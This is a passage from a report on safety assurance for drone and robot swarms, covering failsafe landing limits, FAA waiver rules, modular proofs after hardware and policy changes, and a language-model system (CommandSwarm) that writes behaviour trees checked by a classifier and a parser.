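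However, a drone that makes an expected failsafe landing doesn't count as abnormal, even if it has lost GPS. If the 89 drones in Sydney landed for that reason, none would have counted towards the limit of five. A separate condition requires the pilot to hold the show if the positioning signal is lost for a minute, but many drones can come down by then. A self-organising swarm should therefore also have a limit on failsafe landings, such as three within ten seconds.

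The need for human supervision can also limit how large a swarm grows. The AERoS example requirements give each trained person 5 to 20 robots to monitor, so a swarm of 50 would need at least three people. The requirements also allow fewer than five robots to ask for a trained person's help at once. If the robots ask for help more often as the swarm grows, the operator should stop adding robots even if none has collided.

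After release, records need to show when failures happened. The FAA requires both companies to report quarterly totals of collisions, injuries and drones that made failsafe manoeuvres. A total of 89 failsafe landings could mean one at each of 89 shows or all 89 on one night. To detect common-cause failures, an operator has to keep the figures for each show, with times.

### Which changes void which evidence

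An assurance case applies to one version of the system in one operating envelope. The team has to trace which claims a change affects, but it doesn't always have to start again.

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Proofs and tests of the old policy, and measurements of its computing time | Brake tests and proofs about a separate monitor |
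| More robots | Radio measurements, crowd tests and proofs for a fixed number | Proofs for any number, if their assumptions hold at the new density |
| New hardware | Measurements of sensing, braking and battery life | Proofs whose limits the new parts still meet |
| New site | Evidence about positions, radio, wind and people nearby | Proofs about the controller within the same envelope |

Under the FAA's waivers for drone shows, operators must test firmware updates, new drones and larger shows in a closed area before performing in public. They need a new or amended waiver to use a different model of drone or different show software. An operator could therefore change all the collision-avoidance rules in a firmware update after only a closed-area test, but would have to go back to the FAA to switch to a similar drone from another maker. This division makes some sense for scripted shows, where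 the planned paths keep the drones apart, but less for self-organising swarms, whose safety depends on the updated rules.

The rules can be more flexible for new sites. EASA allows authorities to consider a general permit if the operator has reliable procedures for choosing safe areas and buffers, and the Silver Sky waiver is similar. The operator of the inspection swarm would still need to repeat its position tests, because a legally suitable site can have much stronger signal reflections than the site already tested.

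Modular proofs limit how much engineers must re-prove after a change. Each part has its own contract, like those of Giacomossi and colleagues, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees. When engineers replace a part, they check that the new part meets its guarantee and that the rest of the system still meets the new part's assumptions. If both checks succeed, the proof about the whole system still holds.

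Suppose a heavier battery reduces a drone's braking rate from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, each drone travels 1 metre during the delay and 3.1 while braking. Two drones together travel about 8.25 of the nine metres between them, so they may come within 0.75 metres of each other. Lowering the speed limit to 4.5 metres per second reduces each drone's stopping distance to about 3.4 metres and restores the two-metre gap. The engineers must redo the braking measurements and this arithmetic, but they can keep the radio measurements if the battery doesn't affect them.

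This approach can fail when there are hidden connections between parts of the system. Suppose a new policy takes 0.1 seconds longer to choose an action, increasing the total delay from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds. The braking rule hasn't changed, but it assumes a delay of no more than 0.2 seconds. Two drones travel 7.5 metres before stopping and may be only 1.5 metres apart. A test of the new policy on a fast office computer would not reveal this problem.

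Separate hardware removes some of these connections. Giacomossi and colleagues require that, once their monitor has checked the swarm software's commands, no single fault in that software can cause a hazardous or catastrophic event. If engineers proved this, they could update the swarm software without redoing the main safety proof. But the team has left formal verification of the monitor for future work, and the monitor has no contract on separation yet, so an update to the swarm software would still need new evidence about collisions.

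### Controllers that a language model writes on the spot

Some systems create a new controller for every command, which leaves no time for a release process. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes one that turns spoken or typed commands into behaviour trees, which are robot programs built from simple conditions and actions, such as "is the path clear?" and "approach the target".

The system first translates the order into English. A safety classifier then rejects orders that it classifies as dangerous or outside the swarm's purpose. A language model receives the accepted order with a list of permitted actions and writes a tree. Finally, a conventional program called a parser checks the tree's format and rejects it if it contains any action or condition that isn't on the list, and only the parser can release the tree to the robots.

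Majeed and Majid compared 11 small open models, then trained one of the best, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and trees. They tested it on 50 new orders, with up to two worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Trees accepted before training | Trees accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

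In the best result, the parser accepted 49 of 50 trees. With so few orders, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to almost 100 per cent. The robots never run a rejected tree, so the dangerous trees are those that pass the parser but do the wrong thing. The study didn't measure how common these are. It compared the wording of the trees with reference answers, but trees with similar wording can behave differently. For example, moving one "stop" action can make a robot stop before reaching its target instead of after.

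The parser also cannot detect danger that arises from the swarm as a whole. One test order is to check for a clear path and form a line at the centre. Every action in the tree may be on the list, but if the centre is in front of a fire exit, the finished line will block it. The safety classifier would be unlikely to reject such an ordinary order. It also receives only the translation, so if the translator drops the "not" from "do not enter the store room", the classifier checks the wrong order.

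Majeed and Majid didn't test the classifier separately on unsafe orders, and they ran the swarm only in simulation. They acknowledge that their checks don't prove safety during operation and that the results aren't a complete assurance case. For real use, they recommend geofences, emergency stops, run-time monitors and operator approval for sensitive tasks.

Testing every possible tree in advance isn't practical, because even 12 permitted actions allow almost three million sequences of six. Engineers could instead prove that a monitor below the tree keeps the robots apart whatever actions the tree requests. They could then treat the language model like any other untrusted controller. The proof would cover collisions but not liveness, so the robots could still fail to act. For tasks where that could hurt someone, operators should choose from a library of trees that engineers have already verified.

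### Cost and delay

Developers and regulators both object to the current system of individual permissions but want different safeguards in its place. The drone industry association AUVSI argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that waivers and exemptions have limited the scale of drone operations. The FAA's proposal would make routine permission easier to get but keep thorough reviews for riskier fleets. Daleo reports in the aviation magazine *FLYING* that pilots' groups fear the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. AVweb mentions a US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

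The UK CAA's principle is that "more effort or proof is required where the risk is greater". That is sensible for swarms too, but the frequency of updates also matters. A team that releases a new policy every two weeks has 26 releases a year. If each needs 30 days of full-scale trials, one test swarm can handle only 12. A proved monitor takes more work at the start, but its proof can remain valid through many policy updates. The team could then use shorter trials to check that each new policy still does its job.

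A proof about local rules would be of no use for a scripted show that visits a new venue every week, and the money would be better spent on set-up time and independent launch checks. The case for a modular proof is much stronger for an inspection company that runs the same swarm at 50 plants and updates it every month.

Delaying release can lead to deaths when the swarm's purpose is to find fires or missing people. An operator could start with a small swarm over empty land, with the monitor in place and crews searching as they would without the swarm. Rescuers would get some benefit while the evidence accumulated, and nobody would skip an area because an unproven swarm had reported it clear.
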